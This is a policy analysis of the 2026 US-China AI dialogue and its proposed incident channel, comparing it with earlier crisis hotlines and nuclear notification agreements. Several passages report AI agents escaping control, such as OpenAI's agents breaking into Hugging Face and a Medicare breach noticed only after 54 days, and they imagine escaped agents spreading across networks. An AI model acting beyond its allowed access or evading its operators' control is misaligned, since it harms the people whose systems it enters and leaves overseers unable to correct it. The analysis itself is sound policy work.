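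### Subject, rank and continuity

The nuclear statement covered one decision that both governments already reserved for humans, while the Geneva agenda covered AI risk in general. Several people have since recommended the narrower approach. Industry sources told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that companies were advising the Trump administration to seek targeted deals like the nuclear one. That same month Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested cooperating in limited areas, including communication about AI incidents.

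Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two small groups to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The first group was seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and the second was six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work. The former officials rated only two topics as more likely than not to lead to meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the participants mostly through his own contacts, and the nuclear topic may have scored well because the two governments had already agreed on it once.

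A duty to report an escaped agent would be about as narrow as the nuclear statement agreed in Lima, but harder to keep, because a government can honour the statement without changing what it does. The statement is therefore only weak evidence that the two governments would keep such a duty.

Preparation mattered more than the rank of the people involved. Biden and Xi personally approved both the Geneva talks and the nuclear statement. They approved the talks without settling their purpose, and mid-level officials could not resolve a dispute over export controls on their own. Asia Society points out that neither side had put its arms-control officials in charge at Geneva. For the nuclear statement, the two leaders endorsed a sentence that their staff had spent more than a year negotiating. Kimmel mentions a working group on nuclear command and control that the two governments launched in 2024.

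The nuclear statement has also lasted longer than the dialogue, although Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurances from Trump's team about it. Asia Society still counted it in 2026 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, and in November 2026 Trump and Xi added a broader pledge on human control of military decisions. The statement needs no budget or staff. An incident channel is more like the Geneva dialogue, because it works only while each government keeps people in place who can judge a warning and pass it on. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and a channel that depended on Bessent's or Clayton's personal interest could lapse as easily as the dialogue did.

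## The dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

The two governments resumed official talks on AI in September 2026, in the middle of a trade negotiation. When Trump visited Beijing that May, AI companies and the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian were recommending narrow agreements on AI, but the White House emphasized economic results. The title of its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May refers to deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and the opening refers to confidence for businesses and consumers. Trump and Xi also agreed to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. It is unclear how far they got on AI, but China's commerce ministry counts an exchange in September as the first AI dialogue.

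### One item in a trade round

On Sunday 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and its last sentence, which says the teams also discussed AI. The rest is about trade. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", the regular negotiations that He and Bessent lead. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the dialogue took place during the eighth round of those negotiations, which also covered tariffs, the two new boards and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

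Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV, cited someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. Wallstreetcn republished the post as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

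Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese blogger, offers another explanation for the sudden interest in a channel, retelling a CNN report of 18 September about a near miss that spring. An intelligence analyst with American special operations forces had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

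The blogger links this episode to the channel only by date, since the CNN report appeared two days before the New York talks. Neither government has made the connection, and the trade teams already had a summit to prepare. But the episode shows why it matters what the two governments mean by an AI incident. People believed a false statement from a chatbot and nearly acted on it, although no agent had escaped anyone's control. If the troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have had to explain an AI mistake to Beijing, and the September agreement does not settle whether the new channel would cover such a case.

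### Two texts of one agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet late on the evening of the 25th, and the Chinese government published a list of eight results the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American clause on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in English.

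| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
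| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |
| Date for the channel | None | None |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention; the text uses "AI" throughout |

The two governments state the purpose and promise a channel in almost the same words, which suggests that officials had agreed on the text in advance. That is an improvement on the Geneva talks of 2024, after which their readouts differed greatly.

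The disagreement over the name is harmless so far. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, SI, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The ministry's reply politely declined to adopt the term. American agencies now use SI to mean AI. If they later reserved it for the most advanced systems, China would still count an escaped agent built on a modest model as an AI incident, but the United States might not count it as an SI incident.

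The dates are also unclear. "By November" could mean before November begins, although the Chinese commerce ministry soon said the next dialogue would take place before the end of November. The Korea Times took the American text to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. The word "next" in both texts implies that the New York exchange was the first, but Yeni Safak, citing the American administration, reported that the inaugural talks would be in November. With so little agreement on what counts as a session, either government could later say it had kept its promise.

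In both texts, the promise of an incident channel has its own sentence and doesn't depend on the dialogue. The governments could therefore keep the channel open even if the talks lapsed, as earlier talks did after Geneva. They could also talk for years without opening the channel, because only the talks have a date.

The Chinese text ends with a promise, outside the eight numbered points, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an American agent got into a Chinese air-defence network, the intrusion could be a matter for the military line, the AI channel or both. The governments have not said which officials would call first.

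The two presidents also described the purpose of the talks differently. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was, adding that this was "China's position also". At the White House, Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times. The day after Xi left, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

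Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reported that he went further three days later, saying he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to develop better products than their Chinese rivals. He could hold that view and still support a warning line, but it is harder to reconcile with a dialogue about how to test models before release.

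### Four things neither text defines

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, which offices are at each end of the channel, how long each side has to respond or what information a warning should contain. Berkowitz noticed the lack of a definition of an incident and of guidance on what a warning should contain the day after the White House published its text. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

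Bessent has come closest to describing what counts as an incident, by naming uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as subjects for future talks. But an official could not tell from these subjects how serious a case must be before he calls the other government.

The Huxiu commentary says that who makes that decision matters just as much. It says the two sides have not settled who judges whether something is a serious threat to national security, or whether one government may set the notification threshold alone. If each government decides for itself, it will report only what it wants to share.

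Yuyuan Tantian addressed the same problem in its 2 October post. It proposed that the two countries discuss which situations count as major risks and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should follow if one side fails to report. The post mentions models that escape, so the proposal evidently covers more than misuse by criminals. Yuyuan Tantian also wants other countries to have a say in AI governance, a familiar Chinese position.

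It is unclear how official this list is. The Chinese participant said only that specific questions would wait until November, and the account then lists the proposals without attributing them to the participant. But Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, presented them as the negotiators' plan. Because the account is connected to CCTV, the proposals are unlikely to embarrass Beijing, so they are a reasonable clue to what Chinese officials want, but they are not a negotiating position.

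If they were, Beijing would be asking for more than the September texts provide. A reporting deadline and a penalty for not reporting would create a duty to notify. Both published texts commit the governments only to having a channel, and either side could leave it unused without breaking that commitment.

The same post quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought that cooperation at the federal level might be slow and that California could go first in building trust. California already has a law on reporting serious AI incidents, and most of the leading American laboratories are there. But a state cannot commit the federal government to warn Beijing, so California's main contribution would be making sure that someone in the United States hears about an accident early.

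### Why the economic teams are in charge

Bessent and He Lifeng, the two sides' chief trade negotiators, agreed in that role to establish the AI Dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry counted the understanding on AI among the results of the trade round. This explains why the Treasury leads for the United States and why the ministry has announced most of the details.

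The arrangement has two advantages. Bessent and He both deal directly with their presidents. They also have reasons to keep meeting even when neither is worried about AI, because the summit endorsed tariff reductions covering 30 billion dollars of goods in each direction, and these have to be implemented. The Geneva dialogue had no other business to keep it going, and it ended after one meeting.

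The trade talks also produce groups that do detailed work. *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026) reported that an agriculture group under the new board met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that the commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day. If the two governments set up a similar group for AI incidents, it could work out the four missing definitions without waiting for a vice premier and a treasury secretary to meet.

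A trade dispute could end the AI talks. The two countries have extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, so it expires in January unless they renew it. A government could protest tariffs by cancelling the next round of talks, including those on AI. Either side might also demand concessions for cooperating on accidents, for example by agreeing to report incidents only in return for better access to chips.

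Greer said that American controls on chip exports were not on the agenda in September, according to Huxiu. Keeping export controls separate from the AI dialogue is harder when the same people handle both. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, says that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent may see no contradiction between restricting chips and exchanging warnings about accidents, but He Lifeng could reasonably wonder which matters more to the Treasury.

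An economic channel also lacks some of the people a warning requires. The official accounts of the September exchange name He, Bessent and Greer, but no scientist, military officer or specialist in computer intrusions. Scientists could judge whether a reported accident was technically plausible, and the military could supply officers on duty all night. Trade negotiators can agree that a channel should exist, but the governments would have to assign other people to run it. Nothing public shows that they have.

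### What Bessent added on 10 November

Bessent gave his fullest public account of the plan in New York on 10 November, at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said that neither side should have illusions about their differences on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

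China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. He wanted cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship and listed technology among the areas where the two countries could do more together. Ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a summary based on a Phoenix TV report, says Bessent hoped to build an incident channel with China but doesn't report any comment from Xie about it.

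Bessent spoke of a channel for "serious" incidents, while the September texts refer simply to incidents. The channel should be direct and let either side warn the other promptly. According to EconoTimes, each side would warn about incidents involving its own models.

That last detail, if Bessent meant it strictly, would exclude many of the awkward cases. Suppose an American security firm discovered that an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model had escaped from a server in Brazil and was moving through networks in the United States and China. Beijing might not know about it, and Washington would be warning about a model that was not its own. A channel limited to each government's reports about its own models would not carry this warning. Letting either government report anything serious it had seen would easily fix this, but the receiving government would then have to decide whether the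 report was a warning or an accusation.

Bessent's word "serious" would probably exclude most of the incidents known so far, including the Medicare breach, which had little impact but caused a political row in Australia. An American official applying that standard might keep quiet about a similar breach in China, then be surprised by Beijing's reaction when it found out.

The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) that Bessent said Washington and Beijing were still establishing the channel. He also said that work on a new round of the dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions.

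### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three claims about AI came out of the meeting, and press reports have often treated them as one.

Only the Chinese government's account is in writing. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. This proposal covers AI in general, so it could include an escaped agent. The account doesn't include a reply from Trump or any practical step.

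The second claim comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

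Bessent's wording varied within the interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing where to fly. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times. The second version is much narrower, because an army could follow it and still let software pick the targets once a general had approved the operation. Centrum.cz asks whether one approval per operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

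The Shenzhen pledge covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, which dealt with a single decision. But both governments put the nuclear statement in their written summaries, while the pledge is known only from one American official's description of a private conversation. Even if that description is accurate, Beijing could easily say later that Xi had agreed to less.

The third claim is Trump's remark about "joint guardrails", though he did not say what they would restrict. The remark is a clear change from late September, when he rejected working with Xi on governing AI, but no published document commits him to it.

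Bessent's pledge is about weapons, so it would not cover the accidents that the incident channel is supposed to handle. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved no army. If agents like OpenAI's had disabled a Chinese port, the United States could truthfully have said that it had kept the Shenzhen pledge.

The pledge would not have prevented the near miss with the Chinese cargo ship either. People were involved throughout, and the danger arose because they trusted what the chatbot had told them. A person also stopped the operation, so human involvement can help, but only if somebody has the time and expertise to doubt the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the presidents' understanding. He said without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also thought experts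 still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war.

### No confirmed session and no confirmed line

By early December there was no public confirmation that a working session of the AI Dialogue had taken place in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News had reported beforehand, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had confirmed a session for November 27 and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants. It named no official as its source. The 27th was the day after Thanksgiving, when many American offices are closed, which makes the date a little less likely. Neither government is known to have published a summary, and nobody has said who attended.

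The two sides may have met quietly. They may have counted Shenzhen as the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had expected, since Bessent travelled there with Trump and had said that AI would be a main topic. Or they may have missed their deadline. The commerce ministry's silence proves little, but the ministry announced the agriculture group's meeting within a day. If officials held a session on AI, they either had nothing they wanted to announce or preferred to keep the subject out of the news.

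The evidence on the incident channel is just as thin. Bessent described it as unfinished on 10 November, and reports of his interview after Shenzhen mention no further progress. Neither government has announced that the line is open, named the office that answers it or mentioned a test call. They could have opened it in secret, which would do no harm as long as the right officials knew. But the companies whose agents are most likely to cause an incident would also need to know whom to contact, and there is no sign that anyone has told them.

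Xi said in September that he intended to attend the December G20 summit in the United States, so the presidents may soon have another chance to settle the matter. Until they do, an American official who learned that an AI agent was out of control in a Chinese network would probably have to try the embassy, an existing military line or Bessent's personal contact with He.

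## Earlier hotlines, and why some calls went unanswered

The embassy and the military line have a poor record in emergencies. Since 1998 the United States and China have set up one direct line between their presidents, another between their defence ministries and a third for cybercrime. American officials have had more trouble finding a Chinese counterpart willing and able to talk while the matter was still urgent than they have had with the equipment.

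The presidential line was about a year old when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. President Clinton called the bombing a mistake and tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May.

### The collision off Hainan

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan, where Chinese authorities detained its 24 crew members for 11 days.

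The two militaries had no telephone line of their own. Their 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement provided for meetings about safety at sea and in the air, but not for emergency calls. By American accounts, Chinese officials did not take calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, in the first hours after the collision. He was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, and so should have been well placed to reach the Chinese military. An assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, met him that evening and blamed the United States. American diplomats did not see the crew until two days after the collision.

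Beijing treated responsibility as the main issue. The foreign ministry said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter and then landed without permission. The Americans said Wang had flown dangerously close and their crew had sent distress calls. Beijing wanted an apology, and Washington wanted its crew and aircraft back. The crew went home after Prueher signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. The Chinese government presented the letter as an apology, but American officials denied that it was one.

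Washington could have learned from a faster call how the crew were and who was holding them, which neither side needed to argue about, though the call would not have settled who caused the collision. Similarly, in an early call about a stray AI agent, one government could tell the other what the agent had reached without waiting for anyone to accept blame.

### A defence line that needs an appointment

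In February 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up the Defense Telephone Link, an encrypted line between Washington and Beijing. Defence Secretary Robert Gates and his counterpart, Liang Guanglie, first used it that April. One side requests a conversation and the other decides whether and when to hold it, so the link doesn't connect a caller directly to a decision-maker.

Later agreements added rules about what to communicate. In 2014 the two militaries signed memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. In 2015 they added an annex on encounters in the air, according to United Daily News' *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄* (2026). Another annex that year covered using the telephone link in a crisis.

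The arrangements broke down in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, and the Pentagon said that senior Chinese officers were not returning calls. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, says China also suspended the hotline. China's published list of countermeasures named the cancelled talks but not the hotline, though this made little difference to Americans trying to get through. The underlying weakness, according to Kommersant's *Си Цзиньпин призвал к сотрудничеству ВС Китая и США* (2026), is that a political crisis can interrupt the contacts meant to manage one.

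Six months later China refused a call openly. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and Defence Minister Wei Fenghe. Tan Kefei, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said on 9 February that China had declined because the United States had attacked a civilian airship and had not created the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk.

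China had missed an earlier chance to communicate. Its foreign ministry said that the balloon was doing weather research and that winds had blown it off course. If so, Beijing could have warned the countries in the balloon's path. Its public explanation came on 3 February, a day after the Pentagon announced the balloon's presence, and American officials did not believe it. They kept calling the craft a surveillance balloon, although the Pentagon said in June that it had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States. A government that said its AI agent had strayed would face the same difficulty if it spoke up only after the victim had found the agent.

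Some calls have succeeded. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told the Senate in 2021 that he had spoken to his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021. American intelligence had indicated that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, and Milley wanted to reassure them. Neither call followed a collision or a public humiliation, and Li had an obvious interest in hearing what Milley had to say.

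At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. UA.News reports that the two sides have made only limited use of the hotline since then.

### The cybercrime line of 2015

The closest predecessor of the AI incident channel is a hotline that came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015. The two governments renounced cyber theft for commercial gain and promised to respond promptly when either asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. They also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime that would meet twice a year, with the hotline for problems that arose over those requests.

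The hotline was therefore mainly a way to escalate a request that had stalled. If American investigators traced stolen data to a server in China, they would first ask Chinese police for help. They could use the hotline if the police did not respond or the two sides disagreed about the case. The American attorney general and secretary of homeland security led the dialogue for Washington, and China's minister of public security led it for Beijing. Their departments could investigate crimes, so the line had a more practical basis than one between diplomats.

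The dialogue met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. Officials rehearsed responses to hypothetical incidents and brought the hotline into operation. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. At its only meeting, that October, the two sides endorsed continued use of the hotline for urgent cases. No emergency call on the hotline is publicly known, so there is little evidence of how it would have worked under pressure.

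Its procedures would also be an awkward fit for an escaped AI agent. A request for police help depends on a suspected crime, but the operator of a stray agent may have broken no law. The operator's government would need to make contact before the victim asked for help, because the victim might not have noticed anything yet.

### Authority, permission and risk

Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung in an empty room for hours. One common explanation is that the people near the telephone have no authority to speak. In 2001 an officer at the Hainan airfield could see the American plane, but he could not negotiate the release of its crew. China's defence minister also has less authority than the American defence secretary. He conducts military diplomacy, but the Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands the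 armed forces.

The problem persists. The South China Morning Post, as reported by United Daily News, says the real test of any new arrangement will be whether commanders on both sides are allowed to use it during an incident. An anonymous Chinese analyst quoted in World Journal's *防台海擦槍走火？美中研擬軍事危機協議* (2026) says the existing working groups can deal with close encounters between ships and aircraft, but are too junior to handle a crisis over Taiwan, the South China Sea or nuclear weapons.

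A second explanation is that Chinese officials need a decision from the leadership before they say anything to Washington. Any first statement may commit the government to a version of events, and an official who guesses wrong could suffer for it. A day of silence may therefore mean the leaders are still discussing the matter, but an American caller cannot tell this from indifference or preparation for a fight. The explanation fits 2001 better than 2023, when the Chinese ministry took a position within days and gave its reasons for refusing the call.

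Some Chinese officials also object to the purpose of such lines, arguing that a country that can always call after a dangerous encounter will feel freer to cause one, just as a driver wearing a seat belt might drive faster. Li Shangfu, Wei's successor as defence minister, made a related argument in Singapore in June 2023, when he said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from waters and airspace near China. American officials reply that their forces will keep operating where international law allows, which makes a reliable line more necessary.

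This objection is weaker for an AI accident. American surveillance flights are a deliberate policy that Beijing wants to stop, and it puts some pressure on Washington to reconsider them by not answering. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so refusing to answer a call would not have deterred it. The objection would regain its force if either government used the AI channel to excuse intrusions it had ordered.

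Declining a call can also be a way to protest. In 2022 and 2023 Beijing showed its anger by withholding the conversations that Washington had said it valued most. Either government could do the same with an incident channel, whichever office ran it, unless both believed that closing it would hurt them.

### The unfinished military memorandum

Beijing announced a military memorandum on crisis communication in September 2026, but Washington has shown less visible support for it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that both governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it attributes the memorandum to the Chinese statement. The White House did not include the promised memorandum in its list of results. United Daily News reported that neither the Pentagon nor its Indo-Pacific Command had publicly confirmed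 it by 27 September.

The announcement did not say whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing ones or define which events require a call. According to World Journal's *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄* (2026), people familiar with the talks described a plan for contacts at three levels (presidents, defence ministers and front-line commanders). In their view, the most important part was a direct line between the US Indo-Pacific Command and China's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan. The two commanders, Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Yang Zhibin, had met for the first time in Canada in late August.

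American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to a Pentagon statement relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A principal director from the Pentagon led the American side and a senior colonel led the Chinese side. China's defence ministry called it the fourth meeting of the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. The group first met in October 2020, so it has not always kept to the annual schedule that the Pentagon describes.

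This time the delay seems to come mainly from Washington. The South China Morning Post reported in mid-November that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the memorandum should cover. According to ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y China negocian un acuerdo para prevenir crisis militares* (2026), one of the newspaper's sources said that Beijing wanted to finalize the document but the Americans were divided over committing even to a "minimally useful" level of ambition, and that the same thing had happened at the September summit. These are anonymous accounts in a single newspaper, but they would explain why the White House left the promise out of its list.

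Other military contacts have continued. Naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how well both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for a 2027 meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). When a reporter asked a week later whether China would welcome a visit by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman said only that the two militaries were in regular contact, according to the transcript in 中国军网's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

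On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) did not report that the memorandum had been signed, and still described progress as slow. Nothing published about the memorandum mentions AI. Even if the two militaries sign it soon, it may help only if an AI agent has reached a military system and the officers on the line recognise that as an incident they can discuss.

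### What Washington and Moscow told each other

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed messages rather than speech, so each side had a written text to translate and consider. On 8 June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson sent the message before he had a full account of the attack, because at that point Kosygin needed only an explanation of the aircraft.

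The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 made some warnings mandatory. Each government must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. It must also do so if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. The government whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless. The agreement directs both sides to use the leaders' line for urgent messages.

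For anyone designing an AI channel, the most useful word in the agreement is "unexplained", because it means a government must report an incident even if it does not yet know the cause. Under the agreement, notifying the other government is also separate from admitting fault.

Neither side was eager to report its own mistakes. On 9 November 1979, a training exercise got into the computers of the American air defence command and appeared on screens as a large Soviet missile attack. Officers found the error within minutes. No American warning to Moscow at the time is publicly known, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained to President Carter about the danger. Whether the incident met the threshold for a warning is debatable, because the missiles on the screens did not exist.

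### Routine notices

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Staff are on duty day and night and exchange written notices over a dedicated link. The staff do not negotiate or manage crises, and the leaders kept their separate line. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice before a long-range missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

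Standard forms made the notices routine, so an officer in Moscow could pass on a launch notice without asking the general secretary how to word it. Under New START, a later treaty on nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Frequent use also shows each side that the link works and that somebody reads the messages. The lines between the United States and China have never had comparable everyday traffic.

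In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used the link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the coming election, according to American press reports at the time. The centres could deliver the message quickly, but it was an accusation, and officials described the Russian reply as noncommittal.

China accepted a duty of this kind in 2009, when it signed an agreement with Russia on giving notice of ballistic missile launches. The two countries extended it in 2020, but China has no equivalent agreement with the United States. Still, when China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, the Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, which it welcomed. Beijing evidently accepts some forms of warning. A planned test is easier to announce than an accident, because the leadership has already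 approved it and nobody has to explain a failure.

### After Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, in the worst civilian nuclear accident, but the Soviet government did not announce it until the evening of 28 April. That morning, radiation alarms had gone off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials had worked out that the source was abroad. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which the United States and China both belong.

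The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government concerned must immediately report the accident's nature, time and place to the countries that may be affected and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It then sends further details as it learns them, so the first notice can be incomplete.

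| Arrangement | Trigger | Message | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident Measures Agreement, 1971 | An unexplained or unauthorised nuclear incident, or a suspicious warning signal, that could create a risk of nuclear war | Immediate notice, with no fixed form | The leaders' direct line |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | Nature, time and place; later the cause, weather, measurements and forecasts | National contact points and the IAEA, available at all hours |
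| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Planned missile launches and other events listed in treaties | Standard forms, such as the date, launch area and impact area of a test | A permanently staffed centre in each capital |

A high threshold for notification can leave other governments poorly informed. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that helped build the Taishan nuclear plant in southern China, had warned the US Department of Energy of an "imminent radiological threat" there. Chinese regulators replied that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and that nothing had leaked into the environment. If that was correct, the convention did not require China to notify other countries. But Washington heard the alarming report from Framatome before it had an official explanation from Beijing. The same could happen under a rule that covers only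 serious AI accidents.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The 1971 agreement concerned weapons that the two governments owned and guarded. Private companies run the most capable AI agents and hold the records of what the agents have done. Private companies also run nuclear power stations, but regulators license and inspect the stations and require accident reports. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for 54 days, and until it did, the American government could not have warned Australia through any hotline.

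Nuclear accidents also leave evidence that other countries can measure. Swedish instruments detected a Soviet accident before Moscow disclosed it, and satellites and radar can detect a missile launch. A government has good reason to expect that concealing either would be exposed, so it has more incentive to give early notice. For loss of control over AI, there is no agreed sensor and no pattern of network traffic that both sides would accept as proof. A government that stays silent therefore has a fair chance of escaping blame. If it does give an honest warning, its rival will have no independent measurement to confirm it.

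Diplomats have long had to plan for short warnings, because a missile can cross between continents in about half an hour. But a missile has a limited number of targets and a path that radar can follow, while software can copy itself between machines in many countries at once. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that spread without human help, infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, according to David Moore and colleagues in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). Slammer was far simpler than an AI agent, and no agent is known to have spread that fast on its own. If one did, it could cause widespread damage before an interpreter joined the call.

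The known AI incidents have moved more slowly. It took nine days to establish whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a faster hotline would have shortened that very little. If an agent moved fast, technicians would have to cut connections before ministers spoke, and the ministers' call would serve mainly to keep the victim's government from retaliating.

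## Suspected Chinese intrusions, chip controls and whether a warning would be believed

A call of that kind helps only if the victim's government believes it, and by December 2026 Washington had new reasons to doubt Beijing. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably broken into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture using an AI tool called ARTEX. The unnamed American officials behind the report said they were now "more confident" of the link, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*.

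### What officials have confirmed

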